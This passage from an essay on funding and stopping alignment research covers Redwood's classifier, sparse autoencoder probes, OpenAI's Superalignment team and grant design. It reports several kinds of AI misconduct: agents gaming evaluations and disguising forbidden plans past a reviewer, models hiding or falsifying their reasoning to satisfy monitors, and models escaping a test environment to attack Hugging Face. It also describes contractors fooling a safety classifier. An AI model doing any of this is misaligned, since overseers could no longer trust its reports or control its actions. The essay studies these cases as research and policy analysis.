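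Paid contractors then tried to fool the classifier by writing passages that contained an injury but got a low score. Redwood used another AI model to paraphrase these passages. Redwood also built a tool that let contractors click on a word and see which replacements would lower the score most. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and retrained the classifier.

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. The first classifier cut this to about 0.003%, an 800-fold improvement that came from ordinary training and a strict cutoff, since the classifier had not yet had any adversarial training. After adversarial training the rate was 0.002%. The 0.003% figure rests on only two failures, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from well under 0.001% to about 0.01%, and the test could not show whether adversarial training had helped on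 ordinary stories.

It did help a little against deliberate attacks. A contractor using the tool needed about 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last one. Redwood's original announcement presented the work as progress. A reader soon replied that doubling the attacker's effort was far less than he had hoped, and one of the researchers agreed that they had a long way to go.

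About four months after the paper appeared, the team published a more modest assessment, saying that the project had fallen "well short" of its goal and that the tone of the announcement had been too positive. It added a note to the announcement saying so. One of the researchers had spent about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

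The team also explained what it thought had gone wrong. It had told contractors to get the lowest score they could, so they wrote vague, borderline injuries, and the classifier was trained on few obvious injuries that it had missed. The team had retrained the model only once while contractors were using the new tool, so they could repeat the same tricks. The classifier was also a small model that sometimes failed to understand a sentence. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but the team would have learned little from it about models that understand what they are doing and cause harm anyway.

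Another team could avoid all three problems, so this was an honest negative result about Redwood's classifier. The researchers did not extend it to adversarial training in general, because their own choices might explain the poor results. This left them with the same uncertainty as Soares, but they had published the data, the method and examples of failure, so readers could judge for themselves.

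A donor who judged Redwood by its publications would have counted the project as a success, since a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper. The team itself had aimed much higher, for a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell.

Redwood tried adversarial training on simpler tasks for several more months and then stopped. An academic who advised on that work thought the team could have decided to stop after a month or two. He attributed some of the delay to the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research. Outside critics went further, calling the failure unsurprising after almost a decade of unsuccessful attempts to protect image-recognition systems from similar attacks. The adviser answered that critics can make any ambitious project look doomed once it has failed, and that some of his best work had begun with people telling him it wouldn't succeed. His reply is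 a good defense of choosing the problem, but it does not excuse the delay, which he also criticized.

The critics were also concerned about the funder. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. Open Philanthropy could therefore learn how the research was going without waiting for a report. The critics worried that these ties would bias Open Philanthropy's judgment, and that Redwood had less reason to write up its work for anyone else. They believed Redwood had never published a significant part of its research.

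### Coordinal's $125,000

Coordinal Research was a much smaller organization, and its founder spent much of the time looking for money. It planned to automate safety research. A researcher would request a variation on a published experiment, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and return a report and a record of their work.

After several unsuccessful grant applications, the founder and a partner raised $125,000 in 2025. The money was technically an investment, because it would convert into shares if the company later raised more. The founder thought they had been too cautious with it, since more than half had to go on computing and contractors, and the rest could pay two San Francisco salaries for at most six months. The partner left that October, and a second partner joined in November and left in January 2026.

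The founder then made a last attempt to show that the idea worked. Over about a month, and for about $30,000 in computing costs, the system's average score on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI engineering tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches the reference solution. The founder excluded outliers from these averages. Because the tasks test engineering, a good score did not show that the system could do useful alignment research.

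A friend who tried the company's app in February could not work out how to use it. The founder was exhausted and decided to stop unless somebody funded the work. Coefficient Giving had shown interest in a team that would repeat published research automatically, so the founder asked it for $1 million for one year, eight times the original investment. It declined in April, saying the founder had too little research experience.

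In the postmortem, the founder blames several things besides money. AI companies kept releasing tools that did what Coordinal's did, and newer models soon matched its benchmark results without its help. The founder had tried to be a manager, a researcher and a cloud engineer at once, had shown the work to too few people, and in hindsight wished for clear milestones. The founder also suggests that a grant too small for the work can do harm, because it keeps people trying without a real chance to succeed.

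That last point complicates the case for staged funding, which depends on the first payment buying a useful test. Coordinal spent most of its $125,000 building a platform, and the benchmark results came about ten months after the money arrived, when the founder was nearly ready to give up.

Other founders can learn a good deal from this account. It is less useful to researchers, since it describes the software's features and final scores but not which changes raised the scores or by how much. The founder stopped early partly because he or she had seen that competitors were catching up and that the app confused people. But the founder was also tired and short of money, and might have continued with a million dollars.

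### When the donor fails

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, stopped paying when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, which had nothing to do with the research. According to the 2026 list, the fund had made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety between February and August 2022. Some recipients had to give back what they had already received.

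The fund had promised $6.6 million to Redwood. The list records this as a grant, but Redwood's critics, who had shown Redwood a draft of their review, wrote that it never received the money. If the $18.7 million includes this grant, the fund paid out closer to $12 million. Redwood could survive the loss because Open Philanthropy was already its main donor. A group that relied on FTX for most of its budget might have had to abandon sound work, however good its reporting was.

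### Whether one main donor makes candor easier

In the other three cases, the researchers themselves wrote the public account of what had happened.

| | Who decided to stop | Main source of money | Position when the account appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 program | MIRI's leaders | Open Philanthropy | Most of the year's money had arrived |
| Redwood's classifier | Redwood | Open Philanthropy | Still dependent on the donor |
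| Coordinal | The founder, after which the funder refused more money | One main investor | The funder had already refused |

One explanation is that general support made it easier to be honest. MIRI and Redwood had not promised their donors a particular result, so they could drop an approach and spend the money on something else. The Howard Hughes institute gives life scientists similar freedom. Redwood does not seem to have lost its main donor by being candid. The 2026 list records another $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, after Redwood had published its second reading. That was about half the previous year's amount, but the list gives no reason for the drop.

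This protection mainly covered the organizations and their leaders. Some of MIRI's staff left because the new direction did not suit them, and Redwood let several people go each time it changed course. A junior researcher who thinks a project is failing may therefore have more to lose by saying so than the director does.

The other explanation is that depending on one donor makes candor risky, and that these organizations spoke up because they were unusually safe. Coordinal's founder wrote that a safety nonprofit effectively has one big funder to convince. Applicants it rejects have few alternatives except venture investors, who mostly want security products. Redwood's donor already knew its staff well and could see the work for itself, so it learned little from the published bad news. A grantee the donor barely knew, with one small grant, would have to worry much more about how a disappointing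 report would look.

The first explanation fits MIRI and Redwood better, but it probably doesn't apply to most small grantees. Coordinal is weak evidence about them, because its founder had no application left to damage by the time they wrote the postmortem. Organizations that protected their next grant by keeping quiet about a failure would not appear among these cases. Donors could say how often they renewed a grant after the grantee admitted failure, but so far outsiders have had to rely on grantees even to learn why a donor refused funding, as they did with Coordinal.

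## Alignment research inside companies and on investors' money

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that one of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, had performed worse than a much simpler one, and that the team would give it lower priority. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models, and many alignment researchers hope to use it to catch a model that behaves well only during tests. Both of the team's main goals in an earlier update had concerned sparse autoencoders, but its members drew salaries from a very rich company, so they could change their minds without first persuading a donor or an investor.

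### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. A single number rarely stands for one idea. The number at a given position may be high for text about cats and for text about cars, so a person learns very little from looking at the list.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that rewrites the list as a combination of "features", which researchers hope to be able to label. It works like this:

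1. Take the list of numbers, x, from one layer of the model.
2. Calculate how strongly each of many possible features is present. (The DeepMind team used about 131,000 in one experiment.) Most should come out as zero.
3. Add up the patterns that belong to the active features to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original list.
4. During training, adjust the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

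|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what those texts have in common.

Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should look for, so it might find something unexpected. But they also have no list of correct features to check its results against. In their 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues judged the tool by whether it helped with a task people already cared about.

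### The test it failed

The task was to recognize harmful requests from users, even when they came inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The team used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

The simpler method, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from prompts that people have labeled harmful or harmless. The team compared it with a "sparse probe", which computes the same kind of weighted sum from only a few of the autoencoder's features.

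The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompts and the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a sparse probe uses few features and so should be less likely to fit coincidences in the training examples. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts were meant to look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

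The scores below use the same scale as TrojAI's, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Method | Familiar kinds of prompts | New prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Sparse probe, one feature | Failed to fit even the training prompts | Worse, though sometimes close |
| Sparse probe, about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the original | 0.048 lower than on the original |

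The last row suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the probe needed. After the drop of 0.048, the probe would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with at most one in 1,000 before.

The team checked whether its own setup might have caused the gap. Its autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chatbot conversations, which closed only about half of the gap. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because it had helped the team clean up the data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe trained on the uncorrected data might have learned to detect questions.

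### Whether the team was right to move on

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to make them change direction. They also relied on other groups' failures to remove knowledge from models and steer their behavior with sparse autoencoders. The closest parallel was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could match the autoencoder even at spotting flawed data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they were "initially tricked" by promising results that vanished whenever they found a stronger method to compare against, and that they had really wanted the autoencoders to win.

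This was less independent than it looks, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team also worked on the Kantamneni paper. However, Anthropic researchers found that autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues suggest that the clues in that task were spread throughout the prompt, which suited the way the Anthropic team had combined them.

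The hardest question was why the tool had failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple ideas, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. Or the ideas may be there but current autoencoders capture them poorly, in which case a better one might work. Smith and colleagues thought both probably played a part but said they could not separate them with their data, so they did not rule the method out. They recommended it for exploring puzzling behavior and said they might return to it if somebody made significant progress on its main faults, a condition Pierce's committee never offered for machine translation.

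This was an honest negative result, and it was useful because it also showed developers that linear probes, which need little compute, were good enough to try for monitoring. It was also early termination in a loose sense, because the team reduced its effort in response to evidence about the approach. However, the team had not committed to giving up the method altogether, and nobody outside knows how much money it redirected.

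Later evidence mostly supports the decision. The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may not resemble the artificial data, but autoencoders ought to do well on an easy case.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

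Researchers at OpenAI also had salaries, and a much larger promise. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They were to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI dedicated to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, which AI researchers need much as chemists need a laboratory.)

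OpenAI made some provision for failure, saying in a footnote that it hoped the team's findings would help others plan if the team could not reach high confidence in a solution.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

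*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got an ordinary quarterly allocation, and when it asked for more, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice president, delivered the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was among those involved in the decisions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. One said it had been there from the start. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled.

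The promise was hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team how OpenAI would count the 20%. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units in the first year, or five, or only one or two a year at first with the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, and outsiders could not have shown a breach until 2027. A funder's promise therefore needs dates, as a milestone does.

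None of the reported reasons was a technical finding. The team had published one notable paper, on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, and Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute had held back more ambitious ideas. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would rely on rigorous testing and a tight "feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift away from theories about future models and toward testing models under development. That view of which research is worth doing may be right, but OpenAI had not tested the Superalignment plan and found that it failed, so the episode doesn't count as early termination. Whether it was a wrongful stop is unknown, because the team never had the resources to try its plan.

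People who left OpenAI also had a reason to keep quiet, because their exit agreements let the company take back their shares if they criticized it. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity partly for that reason. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Even an unused clause could discourage a former employee from writing a frank account of a failed project.

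### Conjecture

Some investors have put money into companies founded to do alignment research. Conjecture, a London start-up announced in April 2022, planned to sell products to support its research. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. The critics who reviewed Redwood also reviewed Conjecture, and in 2023 estimated its funding at about $10 million.

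In December 2022, before sparse autoencoders were popular, three researchers at Conjecture published an interim report on using them to separate concepts that are mixed together inside a model. Two months later Conjecture's founders proposed a quite different direction, "cognitive emulation", in which AI systems would be built to reason in steps people can follow. The report's lead researcher left and helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

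In their proposal, the founders explained why they thought large, opaque models were dangerous, but they did not report that interpretability had failed a test. Later in 2023, other groups, including Anthropic, took up autoencoders and made them one of the field's most popular tools. Those groups therefore learned nothing from Conjecture's change of direction about the weaknesses that the DeepMind team measured in 2025.

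### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, also built its first products on sparse autoencoders. The software in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* let users turn individual features of a language model up or down. Goodfire then released Ember, a commercial service that also used autoencoders. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, the company argued that working with features could be significantly more powerful than prompting or retraining a model.

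In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind report, Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* called Ember the company's flagship and listed sparse autoencoders among its researchers' achievements, but did not mention the negative results. One of those results came from Apollo Research, which Goodfire had named as an early user of Ember. Apollo found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception, a finding that Smith and colleagues cite.

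Ten months later Goodfire raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. By then it was offering a broader range of uses for interpretability. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* mentions neither Ember nor sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It describes using interpretability to shape a model during training, which the company said had halved one model's false statements, and to extract scientific knowledge from models, including a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease. That same month the company added a notice to its older pages: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The notice gives no reason. The software may have cost too much to run, had too few users, or not worked well enough, and another company considering a similar product would want to know which.

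Goodfire kept publishing research. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behavior in a model to individual training examples. In the fall of 2026 Goodfire also questioned the reason for building autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, one of its researchers, went back to an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Researchers had treated such neurons as hopelessly mixed up, but Cammarata argued that this one was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

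A second Goodfire post made a similar case for language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), summarizes Goodfire's evidence. For example, when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activity, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If individual neurons are that easy to read, there is much less need for a tool to untangle them.

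Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. A neuron that is easy to explain on ordinary text may still behave unexpectedly on the rare inputs that worry safety researchers most.

These posts are the closest thing to a public explanation of why Goodfire moved on from its old product. They contain arguments for a new approach but no information about how the old product performed for its customers.

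### Who can afford to drop a method

One would expect a team with secure salaries to readily drop a failing method, and a company whose valuation depends on that method to keep pursuing it, as small drug companies did with their only candidates. The DeepMind team fits the first expectation well. Google was not selling autoencoders, and the team moved to other interpretability questions.

Superalignment fits less well. Its staff kept their jobs when the team closed, but they didn't control the computing budget, so they couldn't finish testing the approach or decide when to stop. Researchers with secure salaries can report a failure only if they also have the resources to test their approach.

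The two start-ups contradict the second half. Conjecture changed direction within a year of announcing itself, and Goodfire retired its first product in the same month it announced a billion-dollar valuation. Their investors had apparently invested in a team and a broad goal. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff struggled to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Even though Goodfire had retired its autoencoder product, a price above $5 billion would have been at least four times its February valuation.

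So the incentive probably discourages a company from questioning its basic premise more than from dropping a particular method. Goodfire can drop a way of reading models, but it would find it much harder to announce that reading models does not make them safer, because its whole value depends on the claim that it does. Nobody has tested this, since no such finding has come up. Investor money also seems to have affected whether companies explained why they stopped a line of work more than whether they stopped it. Both start-ups moved on quickly, but neither gave outsiders an account comparable to the DeepMind team's, which covered what it had tried, how it had scored and what might change its mind. With two companies and one team, this difference could easily be chance. DeepMind also had the easier task, because it could measure its tool against a rival in a single experiment.

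### Pressure at the leading companies in 2026

The largest AI companies now have much more at stake than Goodfire. In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. This came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Neither side disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff on existing teams each handle one kind of risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

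Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure does not always win. In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026). Anthropic, which has since gone public, said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

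Many people at these companies are still worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, including researchers and employees at the companies who feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

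Mills also reports what amounts to a negative result. Developers have long checked models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, but her sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy their monitors. If that is right, a widely used safety method is failing on models that outsiders cannot examine. The public learned of this from anonymous employees, much as hospitals learned about Watson from leaked slides. Other researchers, some of whom may be spending grant money to improve the method, cannot learn from a journalist's summary how often it fails or under what conditions.

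## Writing an alignment grant that can be stopped honestly

A funder can't make an AI company publish its failures, but it can set the terms of its own grants. It can promise researchers that honestly reporting failure will end the project but not their careers, and commit itself to stop paying when the evidence suggests the approach is failing. Both promises depend on being able to tell when an approach has failed, which is much easier for some kinds of alignment research than for others.

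### Failures that a benchmark can score

A tester can count how often a sycophantic model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten measurable failures of this kind, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce each one in a small open model.

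For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

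If a model resists pressure in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterward, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, while an ordinary average would have given it 0.33. A method was also disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

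The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark secret from them. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The agents had to finish each write-up before they saw a score, much as researchers fix their plan in a registered report before they have the result.

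A funder could copy most of this, and should also take account of how little the research cost. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of about 150. But Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, so a full run with five of them costs about $960, plus the cost of computing to train the models. A team that wants half a million pounds to reduce sycophancy in a small model should have to beat the best method such a run finds.

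Earlier safety benchmarks often made it hard to tell whether a team had achieved anything. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many of them were highly correlated with models' general capability. A team could meet a milestone on one of those benchmarks by waiting for a better model and switching to it. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each model with itself before and after training. (A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.)

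### Work that only experts can judge

Funders often have to decide whether a line of research is promising before there is anything to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts agree on such judgments. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their ratings.

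Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other experts agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

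A good grant panel could probably do better than 53%. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread one. The proposals also all came from the same AI system, so they may have been more alike than real applications. But another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and more careful reading won't settle those. Baig and colleagues were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion. A panel run this way could settle a few clear cases but should admit that it can't rank the rest.

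Letting an AI model decide would not have helped in August 2026. The best one tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the others did about as well as guessing. Some of those were among the strongest models on general benchmarks, so scores did not simply track capability, although with 92 pairs any score could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. It seems to have been weakest at judging how well a proposal answered the question, which its instructions told it not to focus on, and developers may be able to fix this weakness.

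Writing good proposals seems to be hard for models too. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Their ideas weren't necessarily worse, since researchers don't always publish the best approach.

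### Theory without an agreed test

AISI is funding a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who want to use the economics of incentives and information to work out rules for controlling advanced AI. Reviewers can check the proofs, but nobody will be able to tell in two years whether the theory will help with a system that doesn't exist yet, and there is no score that would justify ending the grant.

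Jennifer Gerbi, acting director of ARPA-E from 2021 to 2023, faced a milder version of this. Some of the agency's programs might show no measurable benefit for two decades or longer. In such cases, she writes in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology), "the process itself must be trusted". An agency head has an interest in saying that, and a funder that asks for nothing will find it hard to tell slow progress from none.

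A funder can reasonably ask for a claim that could turn out to be wrong. The new Alignment Journal applies a similar standard to the papers it accepts, which may offer a theorem, an impossibility result or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". A theorist who has produced nothing like that after several years should expect hard questions. But the funder would do better to support the person for a fixed term, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, than to invent a milestone.

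### The terms of the grant

Where a benchmark exists, the agreement could say this:

1. Before the work starts, the team and the funder agree on a test, a score that counts as a pass, and a simple method that the team must beat. A third party holds the test data and runs the final test once.
2. The money for the first stage ends on a stated date. Within a month of that date the funder decides whether to pay for the second. It may allow one extension of up to three months, for a reason unrelated to the approach, such as illness.
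3. The funder publishes the score, its decision and its reasons. The team publishes its methods, data and code, explains what it thinks went wrong, and names a result that would justify trying again.
4. If the funder stops the project, it pays the team a fixed sum to write the report and find other work, whatever the report concludes.
5. The team may propose new work immediately, and the funder does not hold a properly reported failure against it.

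The third party should have no stake in the answer. NIST did this job for DARPA and IARPA, and a body experienced in testing AI models could do it for alignment grants. AISI, for example, has tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed case in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. But AISI also funds alignment research, so another body would have to hold the tests for AISI's own grants.

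The simple method in the first term would guard against the mistake that Google DeepMind's team caught in its own work, where an elaborate tool looked useful until somebody tried a linear probe. The published reasons should make clear whether the approach failed, the team carried it out badly, or the funder ran out of money or changed its mind. MIRI's donors and imitators never learned which of several causes made its 2017 program fail.

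The program officer who decides to stop a grant also needs some protection. Gerbi points out that an ARPA-E program director who closes a project takes a personal risk, because a colleague or future employer may be leading it. She thinks directors were more willing to close projects because they could move the money to better ones. An alignment funder's rules could likewise let program officers redirect unspent money from a stopped grant to other projects.

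For work that only experts can judge, a panel would have to replace the test. Its members should score the project separately, discuss it, score it again and record how confident they are. The grant should run to its planned end unless most of them are strongly confident that the project has failed.

### What it would cost

Suppose a funder supports twenty projects, of which four are sound. Each project costs £0.5 million up to the decision date and another £1.5 million after it. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the tests.

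| Arrangement | Total cost | Sound projects finished | Cost per sound project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all twenty in full | £40m | 4 | £10m |
| Review that passes three sound and two failing projects | £17.5m | 3 | £5.8m |
| The same review, with £0.1m of wind-down pay for each of the fifteen stopped | £19m | 3 | £6.3m |
| Review that passes half of each kind at random, with wind-down pay | £26m | 2 | £13m |

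The £19 million consists of £10 million for the first stage, £7.5 million to finish five projects, and £1.5 million in wind-down pay. The funder saves £21 million compared with paying for everything, and loses one sound project.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a success is worth. If a success is worth more than £21 million and the funder has no other use for the money, the funder should pay for all twenty. In alignment research, a success could easily be worth that much. But the funder can also use the savings to start more projects. At an average of £0.95 million each, £40 million would cover 42 projects, and at the same rates about six sound ones would reach the end instead of four.

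The additional 22 projects would probably be weaker than the first 20. But even if only one in fifteen of them were sound, the funder would finish slightly more than four sound projects. There seem to be enough applicants to try this, since AISI turned down 41 of the 101 it shortlisted.

The last row of the table shows that a review no better than chance costs more per sound project than no review, because the funder pays to start many sound projects and then stops half of them. Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that they are right, but they can't be very reliable if they agree only 53% of the time. A funder that copies the first four terms of the grant but leaves the decision to a hurried panel could easily make things worse.

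Wind-down pay can cover its own cost, though some funders will dislike it because it looks like a reward for failing. It costs £1.5 million here, the same as finishing one failing project, so it breaks even if it stops just one failing team from persuading reviewers to let it continue out of fear of closure. The pay also buys a report from each team. At £0.1 million each, the reports pay for themselves if one in five saves another funder from spending £0.5 million on the same trial.

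However, one of the fifteen reports would be misleading, because the review would have stopped a sound approach by mistake. That is the best reason to make the team publish its data and say what would change its mind. Publishing only the verdict might put everyone else off a good idea, as happened for years with machine translation.

### Gaming the test

Teams that know the test will try to pass it, even without a good method. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating by their agents and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

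The true number may be higher, because the same model that powered the agents also confirmed the cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Researchers whose salaries depend on the result may try harder to avoid it.

Reruns are easy to prevent and worth preventing. Suppose noisy scores give a useless method a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt. A team that may submit it twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). Allowing only one final run cuts that chance to 5%, and requiring progress on several benchmarks lowers it further.

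A harder problem is that the AI model may recognize the test, even if the team is honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that reason about how they will be graded, and warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A pass should therefore entitle the team only to more research money. If a developer treated it as proof that a method was safe to rely on, the test would do more harm than leaving the method untested and distrusted.

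### Tests that wear out

A test can also become too easy before the decision date. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games for AI models to work out, appeared in March 2026 (Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). R&D World reports that every leading system tested at its launch scored below 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a grant had set 20% as a distant goal in March, that goal would have been far too low six months later. The gap between the two scores is also a reason to specify a test's software and computing budget as well as its questions.

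The best protection is to compare the team's method with the strongest simple alternative available on the decision date, using the same model for both so that a general improvement in AI helps both. If the test is no longer useful at all, the third party could replace it, but only before anyone sees the team's results, and it would have to publish the scores on both versions. This is stricter than ARPA-E's practice of letting program managers soften milestones, but it still allows a project to change somewhat.

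A funder may also conclude, as ARIA did, that companies will soon do the work anyway. That is a sensible reason to stop, but the funder should publish it and make clear that nobody showed the approach to be wrong.

Shorter stages would help with some measurable failures but not all. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, so each test would take far longer than their 30-minute training runs. They worry that this will make alignment progress fall behind capability progress. A funder that insisted on a decision every few months would push its teams toward whatever they could measure in that time.

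### Dangerous findings and slow theory

Some results shouldn't be published in full. A report on why a safeguard failed may also explain how to defeat it, and MIRI feared that its ideas could speed up dangerous AI. But secrecy is also convenient for a team that has simply failed, so a team should not be able to decide on its own to withhold results.

As a compromise, the funder could publish the score and the decision in every case and give the full report to a few qualified outside readers. They would decide which parts to withhold and review that choice after a year. A working attack on a widely used model might stay private until the developer had fixed the weakness, but the fact that a defense had failed would be published immediately. Other researchers would learn less than from a full report, but more than they learn from DARPA's closed archive.

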